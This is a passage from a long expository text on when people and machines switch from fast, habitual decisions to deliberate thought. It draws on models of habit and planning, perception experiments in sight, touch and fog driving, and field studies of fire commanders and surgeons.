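where *VPI(a)* is the value of perfect information about action *a*, meaning the average gain from learning its true value. *R* is the reward the animal usually earns per second and *τ* is the number of seconds that planning takes.

Suppose a delivery driver's usual route is worth 10 to her, and a side street is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. The side street averages 9, so by default she takes the usual route. If she stopped to work out the side street's true value, half the time she would find it was worth 14 and gain 4 by switching, so the value of perfect information is 2 on average. If thinking takes one second, she should do it if she normally earns 1 per second, but not if she earns 3. If the side street could only be worth 8 or 9.9, thinking would gain her nothing, because she would take the usual route either way.

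Under this rule, higher stakes make thinking more worthwhile. If both routes become ten times as valuable, the gain from thinking also grows tenfold, while what she loses by thinking for a second stays the same as long as her usual earnings do. But danger on the road tends to shorten the time available as well as raise the stakes. A driver can partly offset this by slowing down first. At half the speed, the car travels half as far during a second of thought, and its braking distance falls from about 14 metres to under 4.

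Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which creates a regress. Gulati, Soni and Rao (2020) note in *Interleaving Fast and Slow Decision Making* that finding the best amount of effort to spend on a task is generally intractable. Designers therefore use approximations, such as the quick switch between a fast and a slow player that Gulati and colleagues built for the game Pac-Man. Keramati and colleagues avoid the regress by calculating the value of perfect information entirely from the habit system's estimates, with a formula that takes little computation. As a result, the planner's estimates, which may be more accurate, don't affect whether the animal uses the planner.

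### Habit against planning

Keramati and colleagues built on *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). The paper starts from experiments in which hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rats still press when no food arrives. Rats with moderate training press much less, while rats with extensive training keep pressing for food they no longer want.

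Daw and colleagues explain this with two controllers. One stores a single number for each action, which is quick to look up but does not change when the food changes. The other searches through a tree of consequences (lever, pellet, eating), so its estimates reflect the change at once. Both track how uncertain their estimates are, and the one with the less uncertain estimate for an action supplies that action's value.

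Early in training the planner is in charge, because it makes better use of limited experience. But each step of its search adds some error, which further training does not remove. Habit relies on stored values, which improve slowly but don't have this error, so it eventually takes over. The planner can stay in charge if pressing a lever brings one food and pulling a chain brings another, because the rat then has less experience of each action and habit never becomes reliable enough to take over. It can also stay in charge of an action next to the reward, which needs less searching and so adds less error, although the rat evidence for that effect is weaker.

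Brain damage provides some of the best evidence that the two controllers are separate. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, overtrained rats still respond to the change in the food. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to the change.

People show a similar pattern. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, participants planned more as a task became more complex but, worryingly, fell back on habit when it was both complex and uncertain. This may be reasonable if planning has become very unreliable. But comparing planning with habit only identifies which is less uncertain, and both may be bad. In that case, a vehicle would do better with a fallback manoeuvre that the comparison doesn't include, such as pulling over.

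### Levels, systems and competing intuitions

In 1983, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed three levels of human performance, thinking mainly of industrial plant operators. At the skill level, people act smoothly without conscious attention, as when a driver holds her lane. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored rule, such as slowing for a crossing guard. At the knowledge level, they have no rule that fits and must reason from their goals and their understanding of how things work. A driver reaches that level when a police officer waves her the wrong way down a one-way street. On this account, people start to deliberate when a situation is new or their usual rules stop working.

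The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularised the division of thinking into System 1, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and effortful. As *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) summarises the theory, System 2 takes over when a problem is too complex for System 1, but with practice System 1 can later handle the problem.

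De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the usual explanations of how people switch from fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) to slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) are circular. In the standard version, System 2 steps in when System 1's answer conflicts with System 2's. But System 2 can't have an answer until it has done the thinking that the switch is supposed to start. Adding a System 3 to compare the answers doesn't help, because it would need System 2's answer too. Running both systems all the time would remove the need for a switch, but would waste the effort that fast thinking saves.

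His solution is to let System 1 produce several competing intuitions, including the answer that other theorists reserve for System 2. In his simplest version, uncertainty is

*U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|*

where *I₁* and *I₂* are the strengths of two intuitions, from 0 to 1. Deliberation starts when *U* crosses a threshold. If a driver's intuitions to go and to wait have strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, *U* is 0.9 and she will probably stop to think. A single intuition of 0.8 gives 0.2, so she just acts on it. With no intuition at all, *U* is 1. Thinking strengthens or weakens the intuitions, and it ends when *U* falls back below the threshold.

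De Neys's theory requires that people can reach the "deliberate" answer intuitively. He cites experiments in which people who reasoned correctly had often given the right answer when first asked, under time pressure. Dewey replies that it is at least coherent to say that some answers come only from deliberation. De Neys accepts that no experiment can completely rule out a little deliberation in the first answer.

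The formula is also provisional. It gives the same uncertainty for two faint intuitions of 0.1 as for two strong ones of 0.9, so De Neys suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths. But then someone with no intuition would have an uncertainty of zero and would never start thinking, even in a new situation. Neither version includes the stakes, unless the threshold falls when more is at risk.

Research on metacognition, the monitoring of how reliable one's own judgement is and the adjusting of behaviour to it, suggests a similar trigger for further thought. On this view, each quick answer comes with a feeling of rightness, and people think further when that feeling is weak. Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, argue that De Neys overlooked this research, which also uses confidence to help explain when people stop thinking.

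### Are there really two systems?

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories are too vague about what counts as a system to test properly. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh disputed the idea that mental processes fall into two types, one fast, effortless, unconscious and unintentional, and the other slow, effortful, conscious and intentional. Steering fits neither type, because an experienced driver does it with almost no effort, yet does it on purpose and can stop whenever she likes.

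Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had answered earlier versions of these criticisms in 2013. They held that most of the listed features are typical of intuition or deliberation but do not define them. In their view, the defining difference is that deliberation relies on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and intuition does not. They also rejected the assumption that fast answers are biased and slow ones correct.

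This reply deals with the steering example, since it allows a process to be both effortless and intentional. It also makes the theory harder to apply. If speed is only a typical feature, the time somebody takes to respond doesn't prove whether she deliberated.

Much of the theory of when to think holds whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. De Neys says this of his own argument, and the glance calculation needs only one process with an adjustable bound. Engineers can also build two separate modules regardless of how the brain works. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, called the strict division between intuition and deliberation an oversimplification but still thought it a useful starting point for robots.

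### When the fast answer is confidently wrong

A driver has passed the same school 500 times without incident. This morning a van is parked by the gate, with a child behind it. The accounts give different triggers for deliberation, but most predict that she won't stop to think.

| Account | What triggers deliberation | Does she deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Novelty, or rules that stop working | No, the street is familiar |
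| Kahneman | A problem too hard for System 1 | No, it seems easy |
| De Neys | Conflict between intuitions, or no strong one | No, one intuition dominates |
| Metacognition | Low confidence in the first answer | No, it feels right |
| Daw and colleagues | Planning less uncertain than habit | Probably not, after 500 trips |
| Keramati and colleagues | Expected gain above the cost of time | No, habit puts the gain near zero |
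| Booch and colleagues, for machines | No fast solution, high stakes, or a need to explain | Yes, if the system recognises the stakes |

A switch that depends on confidence will miss any error the fast process makes confidently. If a wrong intuition has a strength of 0.9 and the right one 0.2, De Neys's formula gives an uncertainty of only 0.3. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their own rule has a similar gap when new information reaches only the planner, for example through spoken instructions. A driver may hear on the radio that a bridge has closed and still turn towards it, because the news has not lowered the confidence attached to her habitual route.

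Daw and colleagues' model has a partial safeguard in its assumption that the world may change without warning, which keeps each controller's uncertainty above zero. But the habit controller can still be the less uncertain one, and the overtrained rats kept pressing for food they didn't want.

Machines have the same weakness when software calculates the confidence. In 2021, Roy and colleagues wrote that learned models were often overconfident and that robots could not reliably tell when they didn't know something. Their assessment doesn't cover current systems, but the logical problem doesn't depend on the technology. Suppose a fast system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. It reports low confidence in 150 of them, including 30 of the errors. Even if deliberation corrects all 30, the other 20 remain among the 850 decisions that the system didn't flag. Raising the confidence required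 to skip deliberation would catch them only by sending many more sound decisions for review.

Deliberation may also fail to correct the errors that do reach it. De Neys points out that people often use it to find reasons for the answer they already favour. A driver who feels sure the road is clear can spend her extra second thinking of reasons to believe it is.

The alternative is a trigger that doesn't depend on the fast process's confidence. Unexpected feedback can be one, but on the road it may come too late. Checking a random sample of confident decisions would show how often they are wrong, but it wouldn't prevent most of the errors. A rule based on place and time, such as always slowing outside a school at drop-off, works however confident the driver feels. It would have added a few seconds to each of her 500 earlier trips.

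## Laboratory experiments on human perception and doubt

People can weight two sources by their precision, as the fusion formula does, only if they have some idea of how precise each one is. They also need to feel less sure when they are more likely to be wrong, so that they stop and think at the right moments. Psychologists can test both abilities in a laboratory, where they control how noisy the evidence is and know the right answer.

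### Sight and touch

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked four people to judge the height of a virtual raised bar, about 55 mm tall, by looking at it, gripping it between finger and thumb, or doing both. A screen showed the bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, while two motorised devices pushed back against the finger and thumb where its edges should be. The experimenters could make sight less reliable without changing touch by scattering the dots in depth.

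The researchers first tested each sense alone. By touch, people could reliably tell two bars apart when their heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of 4% when the picture was clean and 20% when it was noisiest. From these results, the fusion formula predicts that people using both senses will give sight about 82% of the weight when the picture is clean and only 15% when it is noisiest.

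To find the weights people used, Ernst and Banks made the height people saw differ from the height they felt by up to 6 mm, and no one noticed the difference. As the picture got noisier, people's judgements moved from near the height they saw to near the height they felt, much as the formula predicts. The noise changed randomly from trial to trial and each bar lasted one second, so people must have adjusted the weights within that second.

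This shift in weights is better evidence than the gain in accuracy, although that gain was also close to the prediction. When the picture is clean, adding touch should reduce the smallest detectable difference from 4% to only 3.6%, which is hard to distinguish from the result of ignoring touch.

### Learned expectations

People also have expectations from experience. Körding and Wolpert (2004), in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, asked ten people to reach for a target with a finger they couldn't see. A cursor represented the finger, but a computer shifted it to the right by a different amount on each reach, averaging 1 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor flashed for a tenth of a second as a sharp dot, a small cloud or a large cloud, or didn't appear at all. People could then correct for the shift during the rest of the reach.

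After 1,000 practice reaches, people aimed 0.97 cm to the left of the target when they saw no flash, so they had learned the average shift almost exactly. When they saw a flash, they combined it with that average, and they relied more on the average when the flash was blurrier. The table shows the optimal response under Bayes' rule when the cursor appears to be 2 cm off, using Körding and Wolpert's estimates of people's visual error.

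| Flash | Visual error (standard deviation) | Best estimate of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp dot | 0.36 cm | 1.66 cm |
| Small cloud | 0.67 cm | 1.36 cm |
| Large cloud | 0.80 cm | 1.28 cm |
| None | no information | 1.00 cm |

Two simpler explanations don't fit the results. If people had corrected fully for whatever they saw, blur would have made their reaches more scattered without changing the average. If they had learned a fixed correction by trial and error, it would have been the same at every level of blur, because they only saw where they had ended up after reaches with a sharp dot.

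Körding and Wolpert's experiment is a weaker test of the exact formula than Ernst and Banks's experiment on sight and touch. Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of each sense separately, then used those measurements to predict the result. Körding and Wolpert estimated people's visual error from the same reaches they were trying to explain, by assuming that people followed Bayes' rule. They claim only that the results match the theory qualitatively.

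### One cause or two

Ernst and Banks kept the conflicts between the senses small, at most 11% of the bar's height, and suggested that people might discount one sense if the gap were larger. The camera and lidar that reported objects 14 metres apart posed the same problem.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, tested how people combine sight and sound. Twenty students saw a brief flash, heard a brief burst of noise, or got both at once, each from one of five positions across 20 degrees. They then reported where each had come from. The researchers excluded one student who could hardly locate the sounds, and compared several models of how the other 19 combined the two signals.

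In the study's preferred model, the observer works out the probability that the flash and the sound share a cause, then uses it to weight the fused and separate estimates. With four adjustable parameters, this model accounted for 97% of the variation in responses, against 56% for a model that always fuses the signals. But a model that never fuses them also did much better than the one that always does. On average, people behaved as if they started with only a 28% probability that the signals shared a cause. Using the study's formula and average figures, I calculate that the probability of a shared cause is about 39% when both signals seem to come from straight ahead, and 8% when they seem 20 degrees apart.

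The model also explains an odd result from another laboratory. When people there said that a flash and a sound had separate causes, they placed the sound further from the flash than it really was. The model predicts this because people mostly infer two causes on trials when random noise in their hearing has shifted where they hear the sound away from the flash.

Later work supports this general account. In *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Rohe and Noppeney (2015) used brain scans and found that visual and auditory areas form separate estimates, areas further along fuse them, and only the top of the hierarchy performs causal inference. A review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026), finds that people shift gradually from fusing signals to separating them as the gap between the signals grows, which rules out models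 that always fuse them.

### Where people fall short

In other experiments, people did worse than the ideal. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) lists many studies in which people gave one sense too much weight. It also cites a visual search task in which some locations paid more than others and people failed to earn as much as they could, and another in which they did badly because the items were correlated.

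Such results don't settle whether human perception is optimal. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, argue that behavior is optimal or suboptimal only relative to a set of assumptions, so a general verdict either way is meaningless. A person who seems to choose badly may be choosing well given priorities or a model of the world that the experimenter didn't assume. In the search task with unequal pay, for example, somebody might accept slightly lower earnings to make them more consistent. Cooke and colleagues cite evidence that people differ in how much they dislike variable losses. People who do badly with correlated items may be treating them as independent, as in the earlier camera and lidar example.

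This defence can explain too much, since almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of losses and beliefs. It becomes testable only when researchers measure those losses and beliefs separately, as Ernst and Banks did with the reliability of each sense. It also matters less in driving, because a driver who wrongly treats two clues as independent will be overconfident whether we blame her reasoning or her model.

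Stocker (2019), in *Credo for optimality*, agrees that the label is unhelpful for comparing models but points out that the search for optimal behaviour produced many of them. He would keep the assumption of optimality and add the brain's known limits to it. Those limits may be severe. Most experiments offer two possible answers, but a driver at a busy junction usually has more than two possibilities to consider. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more than two answers and concluded that most of the sensory information is lost before the decision.

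People also seem to do worse when a judgement depends on reasoning rather than perception. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* contrasts near-optimal perception with people's tendency to ignore how common each occupation is when they guess a stranger's occupation from a description. Mistaking the camera's hit rate in the earlier example for the probability that a person is present would be the same error.

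### Driving in fog

The best-known attempt to apply this research to driving began with a paper that Robert Snowden and two colleagues published in *Nature* in 1998. According to The Independent, people in their tests judged a simulated landscape to be moving more slowly when it was misty or foggy. When asked to drive at set speeds along a winding road, they sped up as visibility got worse. This offered a simple explanation for motorway pile-ups: drivers go too fast in fog because they underestimate their speed. It also fitted the Bayesian account, in which people expect slow movement more often than fast, so their estimates should shift towards slow when visual evidence is weak.

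Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, objected that earlier studies had simulated fog wrongly, by reducing the contrast of everything in the scene equally. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, likens this to looking through a fogged-up windscreen. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, because more droplets lie in between. Pretto and colleagues simulated both kinds of fog, matched them for overall contrast, and showed them on a screen that filled almost the whole field of view. Twelve experienced drivers compared the speeds of pairs of scenes, and ten others tried to drive at speeds they had practised in clear conditions.

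| View | Speed that looked as fast as 65 km/h in clear air | Average speed driven |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 55 km/h | 77 km/h |
| Severe fog | 42 km/h | 71 km/h |
| Moderate uniform haze | 96 km/h | 94 km/h |
| Severe uniform haze | 95 km/h | 101 km/h |

The uniform haze reproduced the earlier result, while the realistic fog reversed it. Pretto and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because fog hides the centre of a driver's view, where the distant road is, and leaves the edges clear. They tested this idea with an invented "anti-fog" that hides near objects and leaves distant ones visible. Ten drivers trying to hold 60 km/h averaged 68 in clear air, 53 in fog and 104 in anti-fog. Culham finds the explanation plausible but notes that the difference between near and far, or between the upper and lower parts of the view, might matter instead.

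Snowden's result probably holds for a dirty windscreen but not for fog. Existing Bayesian models of speed perception don't explain the reversal, because they don't allow for contrast that varies across the scene.

Feeling fast doesn't make drivers safe, though. In the severe fog, objects faded almost completely at about 10 metres. At 71 km/h, a driver with the 1.6-second reaction time given earlier needs about 56 metres to stop on a dry road. The drivers were trying to match a set speed on an empty road, so the experiment doesn't show what speed they would have chosen. They also averaged 85 km/h in clear air, although the three target speeds averaged 63 km/h, which makes the absolute speeds hard to trust. A reviewer of *Foggy perception slows us down* pointed out that the experiment lacked landmarks, bends and other road users. The researchers replied that they had left the roadside bare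 so that drivers couldn't judge their speed by counting trees or slow down for fear of hitting them.

Short gaps between cars may help explain pile-ups in fog. *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (Saffarian, Happee and de Winter, 2012) cites motorway measurements from 1980 in which about 30% of vehicles followed within two seconds when visibility was 150 metres, about 2.5 times the share in clear weather. In the paper's simulator experiment, 27 people steered while a controller kept their car at set distances behind another. In fog, they felt more at risk and steered more when the car ahead was out of sight. Following closely may therefore feel safer because it gives drivers something to steer by, even though it leaves them less room to stop.

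### Knowing how reliable you are

The cue-combination experiments suggest that perception takes account of sensory noise, but not that it does so accurately. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025) tested that accuracy by fitting models to each participant's answers in five tasks, including locating sounds, judging whether a sound or a flash came first, and deciding whether the two had the same source. It found that people underestimated how uncertain their hearing was when making these judgments.

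Such an error affects both the weights and the person's estimate of how likely two signals are to share a cause. If a participant in the 2007 experiment believed her hearing was twice as precise as it was, she would not expect it to be off by as much as it sometimes was. For a flash and a sound that seemed 10 degrees apart, she would therefore put the probability of a shared cause at about 14% instead of 28%.

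People can use a rough sense of their own uncertainty. In Cassey, Evens and colleagues' *Adaptive Sampling of Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2013), participants had a fixed time to compare two patterns of moving dots and could see only the one they were looking at. The best strategy was to spend more time on the noisier pattern. Participants did this, and the extra time they spent on it was related to their own uncertainty about the patterns.

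Researchers usually study conscious doubt by asking people how confident they are after each answer. From these ratings they can work out calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and metacognitive sensitivity, which is how much more confident people are when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose two drivers each judge 100 scenes, get 80 right, and say they are sure about 70. If the first driver was right about all 70 of those scenes and the second was right about only 56, the first has greater metacognitive sensitivity, because the second was sure about 70% of both the right answers and the wrong ones.

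| | Right when sure | Right when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 66 of 70 | 14 of 30 |
| Driver B | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 |

A and B are equally accurate and equally confident, but only A's confidence helps distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. If we pick one of her right answers and one of her wrong ones at random, she was more confident in the right one 81% of the time, counting ties as half. For B the figure is 50%, the same as guessing. Advice to slow down when unsure would help A but do little for B.

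Comparing how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy is hard because errors are easier to notice when the task is easy. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called meta-*d′* to address this. It builds on *d′*, which measures how well someone can tell two stimuli apart. Meta-*d′* is the value of *d′* that would produce a person's confidence ratings if she made full use of the information behind her answers. If it is lower than her actual *d′*, her confidence ratings don't reflect some of that information.

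### What prompts a second thought

In experiments published in 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues tested whether doubt leads people to think again. For each reasoning problem, people gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to give a final answer. When the first answer felt less right, they spent longer rethinking and were more likely to change it. But the feeling depended on how easily the answer had come to mind, and a wrong answer can come to mind very easily.

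Conflict-detection experiments test whether people who get an answer wrong show signs of doubt. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though the answer is 5. In 2013, De Neys and two colleagues compared this problem with a version in which the easy answer was correct. People who got the original wrong were less confident in their answer than people were in the easy version, which suggests that many of them sensed a problem, though this doubt wasn't enough to lead them to the right answer.

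These findings support the idea that weak confidence triggers deliberation, but they come from word problems that don't change while people think. A driver has limited time to reconsider her first judgment, and she may never find out that it was wrong.

### From a thousand trials to one emergency

Experimenters must repeat a laboratory task to separate a person's strategy from noise. Körding and Wolpert left out everyone's first 1,000 reaches and analysed the next 1,000. Drivers don't get that much practice at reacting to an emergency such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

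Making the hazard rare in the laboratory doesn't solve this. If it appeared once in 1,000 trials, ten people doing 2,000 trials each would encounter it 20 times in total. If they missed two of those 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. They would also be watching for the hazard after encountering it once.

The results on learned expectations suggest what might go wrong. People rely more on what they expect when they can see less, and years of uneventful driving teach them to expect an empty road. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child is behind the van. In clear air she glimpses a movement that is 500 times as likely if a child is there, which raises the probability to about one in three. In fog the same glimpse might be only 10 times as likely if a child is there, which raises the probability to about 1%, so she would be right to think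 that there is probably nobody there.

If each mistake is as bad as it was in the parked van example, she should still brake, because 1% is twice the threshold. The reaching task can't show whether she would, because participants had to get as close to the target as possible. Missing to the left was as bad as missing to the right, and no mistake was a thousand times worse than another.

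## Field studies of experienced decision makers

Drivers and surgeons learn from years of real cases in which mistakes can kill. Laboratories can rarely reproduce that experience, so some researchers study experts at work or after an emergency. In a critical-incident interview, an expert recounts one difficult case from start to finish. The interviewer then goes back over it and asks what the expert saw, expected and considered at each point. Other researchers watch experts on the job, or ask them to think aloud while doing a task or watching a recording of it.

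### Fire commanders

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), a study for the US Army. They also rode along on some fire calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby.

Each interview took about two hours. The officer first described the whole incident, and the interviewers then built a timeline and looked for decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. Officers often couldn't think of an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested an option themselves. They analysed 156 decision points from 32 incidents, counting one huge fire at an oil pumping station as three incidents.

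| How the commander chose | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Commanders recognised what to do at 81% of the decision points and compared options at 12%. (The study's discussion section gives 16 comparisons instead of 18, which would be 10%.) Most commanders didn't feel that they had made a decision. Klein and colleagues had expected them to narrow each choice to two options and compare those.

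At the pumping station, a ruptured tank had sent up flames more than 50 feet high, and the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. "Our heads were like stone," one said. The fire took seven days to contain, and the chiefs succeeded largely because they eventually brought in consultants who knew such fires. In Rasmussen's terms, the chiefs had no rules that applied and had to reason from what they knew. This fits the theories in which novelty triggers deliberation, but these chiefs also had more time and made most of their decisions in groups, and either could have led them to compare options more.

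### One option at a time

Klein and colleagues call their account the recognition-primed decision model. A fire commander matches the scene to a type he knows, using cues such as the colour of the smoke and the layout of the building. He then has an idea of what should happen next and a usual response, often with a second as a backup. If he has doubts and time allows, he imagines carrying out the response. He then acts on it, adapts it, or rejects it and considers the next one.

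In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a motorway bridge. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for the same reason, then could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. In less than a minute he had reached his fourth idea, the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens easily from behind.

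The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Taking the first workable option, which Simon called satisficing, is quick, but the decision maker may never think of a better one.

Expectations matter most when part of the scene is out of sight. At a plastics factory, a fire commander knew that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the main fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the main fire was deeper inside. In a burning house, another commander sprayed what looked like the main fire, but the water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was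 in the basement.

This second commander avoided a problem with Bayesian reasoning, which can't raise the probability of a possibility the agent hasn't considered. Suppose he had considered only two possibilities, that the fire was shrinking or that it was growing, and thought them equally likely. If what he noticed had a 1% chance of happening in a shrinking fire and a 2% chance in a growing one, Bayes' rule would make a growing fire 67% likely. But the denominator, the total probability of what he noticed, would be only 1.5%. If his observations usually have a much higher probability than that, his list of possibilities is probably incomplete. He can then take a fallback action, such as leaving, without knowing what is missing.

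Gathering information also took time. One commander went down alone to find a fire in a restaurant's lower basement, then had to run back up several flights of stairs and lead the hose crew to it. Another, walking around a factory, saw flames coming through a wall and ordered the hoses onto them without finishing his inspection.

### When surgeons slow down

Experts who work by recognition need a way to notice when recognition isn't enough. For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) interviewed 28 surgeons. They also watched five surgeons, either interviewees or their peers, perform 29 operations over 147 hours. They use "slowing down" to mean shifting attention from routine to effortful work, though the surgeon's hands may keep moving at the same pace.

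Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) describes four ways surgeons slowed down. Some stopped altogether to look at a scan or ask a colleague for help. Others told people to be quiet, or dropped out of a conversation. In the mildest form, which the study calls fine-tuning, they briefly attended to something small as they worked.

A companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), separates planned triggers for slowing down from unplanned ones. Surgeons know before they start that tying off certain blood vessels near the thyroid will need care, or that a patient's scan looks abnormal. An unplanned trigger might be a tumour that turns out to be stuck to the tissue around it. A planned slowdown doesn't depend on the surgeon feeling unsure at that moment, but an unplanned one requires her to notice something. Surgeons said that tiredness and confidence affected whether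 they slowed down.

Surgeons also described "drifting", in which they stayed in routine mode when the operation called for more attention, and made an error or nearly did. In a passage quoted by HealthLeaders Media, Moulton and colleagues acknowledge that an error is often the only evidence of drifting. Nobody counts the times a surgeon drifts without consequence, so the study can't show how common drifting is or how often it causes harm.

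Experts may not agree on when to slow down. Laurent St-Martin, working with Moulton's group, showed videos of keyhole gallbladder operations to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 such operations, and asked them to think aloud. Some moments worried most of the surgeons, but their concerns varied considerably. We can't tell from the videos alone whether some surgeons missed real dangers or had different but equally safe ways of working.

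### Doubtful images

Ultrasound is closer to the problem of unreliable sensors, since the radiologist works from a noisy picture of something she can't see directly. *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* reports observations of radiologists examining outpatients. Most moments of slowing down followed something unplanned, either a remark by the patient or an image that was unexpected or hard to explain. Sometimes radiologists slowed down because something they expected to see wasn't there. As with the smoke that failed to turn white, missing information prompts thought only in someone who knows what should have appeared.

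The researchers found no planned triggers, possibly because the radiologist is still making the scans, whereas a surgeon can study scans before operating.

Drone crews face a similar task when they search for missing people. One person flies the drone, another examines its camera images and a third supervises. *Understanding Human Decision-Making when Controlling UAVs in a Search and Rescue Application* (Hart, Banks and colleagues, 2022) found that the person examining the images had received less research attention than the pilot. The paper compares models of decision making without observing any crews. Hart and colleagues criticize the recognition-primed model for placing mental simulation entirely inside the decision maker's head and leaving out new information from a changing scene. They prefer a model in which knowledge, action and the surroundings keep influencing one another.

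The objection is a fair criticism of the model as a diagram, but less fair of the fire study, where commanders in most incidents changed their understanding of the situation three to five times as new information came in. Still, a commander can go and feel the roof himself, while someone examining drone images has only what the camera sends back.

### Hindsight and missing cases

In the fire interviews, everybody knew how each incident had ended. The commander who left the burning house attributed his decision to a sixth sense. The researchers, who by then knew about the basement, proposed that he left because the heat, noise and water didn't fit together. Their explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it through the interview.

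A commander would also be unlikely to choose an evacuation after which nothing happened as his most challenging incident. Suppose he had ordered 20 evacuations on such a feeling and one floor had collapsed. Leaving might have been right every time, given what was at stake, but an interviewer who heard only about the collapse would greatly overestimate how well the commander could predict one.

Another weakness is that the study relied on memory. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years before the interview, and people can't always report accurately how they reached a decision. Klein and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking officers what they had seen and heard at each moment, instead of why they had acted. They also looked for evidence of comparison first and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. Officers insisted that they hadn't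 compared options, so they probably weren't just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear. But they might not remember a comparison that lasted half a second. The researchers also didn't formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way, and they present their model as a hypothesis.

The fire study and Moulton's work both studied mostly people likely to be good at their jobs. The fire officers held senior ranks, and Moulton and colleagues chose surgeons with a reputation for good judgement. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether weaker commanders also think they recognise a situation and act at once, but get it wrong. Klein and colleagues didn't score whether decisions were correct, so the 81% describes how experienced commanders choose but doesn't measure how good their choices are.

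Laboratory experiments can score decisions, but they usually give people a set of options to choose from. Klein and colleagues looked for decisions of that kind and found none among the 156 decisions they studied. Experiments also tend to leave out cues that take years to learn. At a plastics factory, a fire commander climbed onto the roof, felt that it was spongy and ordered his men off. Inexperienced firefighters think every roof feels spongy, so recognizing a dangerous one takes experience.

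### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Klein mainly studied its successes. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets out where they agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings an answer to mind from memory. In their view, it deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the person has had enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them.

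Their example of nurses caring for newborn babies meets both conditions. Some of these nurses could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Interviews about particular babies revealed the cues, including some that were not in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings. The blood tests provided an independent check on the nurses' judgments, which the fire study lacked.

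Stock pickers lack reliable cues because the price of a share already reflects what the public knows. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding may have cues but have had no chance to learn them. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because he, not washing his hands between patients, gave them the disease.

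It can be hard to tell in advance whether an environment is regular enough for experts to develop skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock took about 15 years to establish that experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. Skill can also vary between tasks within a profession. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud.

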